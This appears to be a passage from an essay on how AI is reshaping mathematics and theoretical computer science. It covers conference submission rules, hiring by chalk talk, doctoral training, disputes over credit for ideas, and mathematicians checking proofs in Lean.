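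The rules did not keep the number of submissions within the forecast, but they may have reduced it, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50 and 66 percent, compared with about 108 percent for STOC. The comparison is not quite fair, because the committee already had the SODA and ITCS figures when it explained its rules, before STOC's deadline of 2 November. In the four weeks before that deadline, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which gave theorists plenty to write about. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, grew even faster, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

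The five-paper limit probably made little difference to the total number of papers. At least one author is on exactly five, but people who each submit a single AI-written paper never reach the limit, and a thousand of them could add a thousand papers. The limit is more likely to affect senior researchers who write papers with many students.

If each paper gets three reviews, the 99 committee members will each have to write or delegate about 50, compared with 24 if there had been 800 papers. Watching every video once would take one person about 700 hours, so reviewers will probably use the videos mainly when they suspect that authors don't understand their own paper, which is one of the uses the committee suggests. The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. A better test of the rules will come in June, when authors have to take questions about their accepted papers.

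ITCS allows only people as authors, following the policies of two other theory conferences, STOC 2026 and FOCS 2026. STOC had already offered authors feedback on their 2026 papers from a tool based on Gemini, which STOC's *Experimental Program* describes as a way to find technical mistakes before the deadline.

Thirty-two mathematicians discussed similar changes at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) on 22 and 23 October. Their recommendations, published in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), include repositories for AI-generated results and outlets for good exposition. They left journal publication as a possible topic for a future summit. They suggested that large groups could list who did the analysis, validation, writing and other work, as laboratory scientists do. Where the roles aren't clear, they said, the authors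 should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it, even if Lean has checked the proof.

### Hiring when papers are cheap

A group of theory faculty has proposed two changes to hiring, in a statement that Fortnow quotes. Committees would consider any number of works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. They would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, for instance in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard.

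Fortnow thinks this is reasonable advice for departments, and asks why it took AI for them to put quality ahead of quantity. He repeats a saying that deans "can't read but they can count." Committees also counted papers, so young researchers had long been publishing ones that were just good enough to get into a conference.

People who write a few papers slowly and know them thoroughly would gain from the proposal. So would people who can't afford the best models, because a committee that counts papers partly rewards access to AI. Candidates who are good at getting results out of a model but can't explain them would lose.

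The cut-off date also divides candidates by age. Somebody who finished a doctorate in 2023 can present papers written when a paper was fairly good evidence of ability. A student who started in 2025 may have only papers from after the cut-off, so the youngest candidates depend most on the interview.

But a department can hear chalk talks from only a handful of finalists, chosen from a much larger pile of written applications. If papers no longer help with that choice, committees may rely more on the reputation of a candidate's university and adviser. This could hurt people from little-known universities most, because a strong list of publications used to help them get noticed.

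Recommendation letters won't make up for this. Fortnow says that letter writers in computer science are as positive as they can be without lying, and that many letters now seem to be written by AI. He suggests that hiring committees use AI too, both to interview candidates about their research and to read applications. He says it would read them more thoroughly than professors do, especially applications from universities the professors know less about. He suspects that departments would feel queasy about this, but human readers aren't always careful. When he chaired a department, he asked each applicant for a single paper, and he isn't sure that anyone always read it.

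The Harvard CMSA group wants mathematicians to stop placing the most value on proving a result first, particularly when AI can produce the argument with little work. It wants departments to credit other contributions instead, including asking new questions, formalizing proofs, maintaining shared projects and turning machine-checked proofs into readable mathematics. It also wants departments to value the expertise people gain by proving something independently, even if AI-generated work overlaps with it. This would help a student whose theorem turned up in a release like OpenAI's, but a committee would still have to find out whether the student had worked independently.

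Talking to the student is probably the best way to find out. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that hiring committees rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and stop treating papers alone as decisive. The Harvard group suggests that departments consider accepting research statements without future plans during the transition. That seems sensible because nobody knows which problems will still be open by the interview.

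### Jobs and fears about jobs

It is too early to tell how much AI has affected academic jobs. In Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), Fortnow reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science is falling, yet quite a few departments are advertising several positions. He suspects that new AI degree programmes are keeping up demand for staff. Most of the hiring he sees is at universities with large endowments and at the main state universities, while many others have cut or frozen hiring. He thinks a candidate may now find it easier to get a job at a top university than at a middling one.

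His evidence is anecdotal and covers computer science, and he also blames visa policy, federal research funding and a shrinking number of young people. Mathematics departments share some of these problems, so a fall in mathematics hiring would not by itself show that universities had decided they needed fewer mathematicians because of AI.

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, all at MIT, surveyed graduate students and postdocs, for whom they think the personal stakes are highest. The public had mostly heard from Fields medallists, AI companies and established professors. People at almost 60 institutions gave anonymous answers to questions about careers, the use of AI, its effect on their own research and the long-term health of the field. The survey can record what young mathematicians expect, but testing those expectations would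 require application and hiring figures over several years.

The expectation that AI will replace mathematicians can discourage students even if it is wrong. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, a September paper on doctoral education, warns that talented students may conclude that graduate work in mathematics has no meaningful future. Alex Kontorovich says doctoral students hear on social media, and from their peers and some famous professors, that "math is solved" and that they should leave while they can. He disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue with Thomas Koberda, he begins his reply by claiming that people will still be paid to do mathematics.

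### A problem that has to stay open for four years

A doctoral student in mathematics traditionally gets a small open problem from an adviser. Ideally the problem is close to the adviser's work, solvable in three or four years, and of no urgent interest to anyone else. To solve it, the student has to learn the tools of the area and get used to being stuck. The resulting theorem adds modestly to the subject and shows future employers that the student can do research.

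If a model can solve a student's problem in one attempt, the theorem is nearly worthless as evidence of the student's ability. Lemire (2026) writes in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good thesis in a few weeks. The student can still learn from the problem, as Timothy Gowers did from his cubes. But it takes a lot of discipline to stay stuck for a month when a model could give the answer immediately.

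Advisers also find it harder to choose a problem for a student. They can try it on a model first, but a problem the model solves is only an exercise, and one it fails to solve may well be too hard for a beginner. A suitable problem also has to stay open until the student finishes. If we assume, for illustration, a 30 percent chance each year that somebody's model will solve it, the chance that it stays open for four years is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent.

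*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes treating the doctorate as an apprenticeship in looking after the discipline. Students would still solve problems independently, but other work that programmes now treat as a side duty would also become central. Collaborative skills would matter more, including combining results from people and machines, giving credit carefully and recognising when somebody else has better judgement.

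*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) keeps the dissertation but suggests that students explicitly defend its definitions, its examples, the structure of its proofs and any work they did with AI. For instance, an examiner of a thesis on the generalized Riemann hypothesis could ask why the statement leaves out zeros on the edge of the strip. A student who understood the reason could give an L-function that has such zeros. Such an answer is harder to fake than a written chapter, and the exchange takes only a few minutes of the examiner's time.

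A thesis could also explain and improve a proof that AI has found, as Lei and Ren did with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. But AI is good at explaining proofs too, so a readable account may soon be no better than a theorem as evidence of a student's ability. The student would have to add something. Lei and Ren, for example, showed that the force could be arbitrarily small.

Problems that are too big for one person are another possibility. Etingof and Gerovitch outline a research laboratory in which a group thinks together and uses AI carefully, checking its output. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, suggests problems on the border between mathematics and physics. Physicists often reach correct equations by arguments that aren't rigorous, and it can take mathematicians years to derive one rigorously. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the Boltzmann equation,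 which describes a gas as a whole, from the collisions of individual hard spheres. Buckmaster thinks AI could make similar derivations possible for other physical theories where the work would be out of reach by hand.

Departments have only begun to discuss these options. Twenty-four mathematicians met in September and wrote recommendations that they hope each department will use as a starting point, according to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026). A group of symplectic geometers published advice for students and supervisors in Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They concede that their advice might soon be obsolete, but they are firm that mathematicians must decide which questions are important and never delegate this to a machine. Under the old system, students often learned to do this later,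 because the adviser usually chose the problem.

### Who gets to use a student's ideas

Buckmaster argues that the race to be first to solve a famous problem is over, and that today's graduate students and postdocs will decide what mathematics becomes. He therefore thinks older mathematicians have a responsibility to protect young people's ideas and recognise their contributions.

Buckmaster is concerned that AI companies compete with their own customers. Mathematicians put unpublished work, private notes and grant applications into the companies' products. He accuses the companies of strip-mining this data and calls the conflict of interest "egregious". The companies also have internal models that the public can't use, and far more computing power than any university. He expects the gap in computing to narrow. Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer that the public could not use, and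 a phone now plays much stronger chess.

Buckmaster was a party to the dispute over credit for Navier-Stokes, and nobody has established that OpenAI used his drafts. But the conflict of interest exists whether or not it did. Buckmaster was an established professor with a finished theorem, and newspapers reported his complaint. A student with half an idea in a chat log is in a weaker position and would struggle to prove that the idea was theirs.

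Students could keep their ideas away from commercial AI, but they would then compete for jobs against people who use it. Publishing early gives them a dated record, as does STOC's rule on public submissions, but early publication also lets anyone with a stronger model start on the next step the same day. Credit from hiring committees for independent work may therefore protect students better than secrecy.

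### Ten hours of Lean

AI has already improved how some mathematicians check their own proofs day to day. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes how he began checking his proofs this way with very little training. In 2023 he was a postdoc at ETH Zürich, where his colleague Jaume de Dios Pont was convinced that AI would soon be extremely powerful. They guessed that it would learn to write code before it learned to prove theorems, and so might one day formalize research papers. Neither of them knew Lean, so de Dios Pont offered to teach a course on it.

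Taylor took the course in the autumn of 2025. It started with the Natural Number Game, an introduction to Lean in which players prove facts about arithmetic, then covered some theory and went on to reading and writing proofs. He missed several lectures and thinks he was probably the worst student. But about 10 hours of teaching were enough for him to check later that an AI had formalized his papers correctly.

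In February 2026 de Dios Pont suggested trying this on their own work, and within a month they had formalized two joint papers in Lean. The work was hard and the code was very poor, but the process has since become much easier and the code much better. More than a dozen people in their research community have now verified their own papers. One of them, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March, became fluent in a few weeks and has since produced several million lines of code.

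Taylor uses AI models to write Lean code in two ways. To find out quickly whether a theorem is correct, he gives the model little input. To explore how a large proof fits together, he guides the definitions and statements himself and leaves the rest of the code to the model. The second method also guards against a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem.

He also uses Lean for what he calls checkpoints. A long paper on partial differential equations, such as those that describe fluids, may run to more than 100 pages and divide into five or six largely separate parts. He finds fitting the parts together at the end one of the stressful things about writing such a paper. If an early part controls four derivatives of a solution and a later part, written months afterwards, needs five, an author working without Lean might not notice until the last week, if at all. Lean would reject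 the step that joins the two parts. Once Lean has accepted a part, the authors can also try a riskier idea in the next one without worrying about what they have already proved.

This is a very different use of AI from the October release. The authors know what they are trying to prove, and they can read the formal statement because they wrote the theorem. If more authors worked this way, referees would have less to check, but they would still have to read the prose because the Lean proof may take a different route from the paper. Working this way requires a subscription to a leading model, which adds to the advantage of people who can pay for one.

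The group is also trying to produce code that others can use. David Muñoz-Lahoz is building a Lean library for Banach lattices, which are spaces where one can measure the size of functions and compare them with one another. He had the core theory in place within two months and then began teaching others to contribute. Taylor mostly lets the AI write the code, although he thinks that formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because one has to find the best statement and the most efficient proof.
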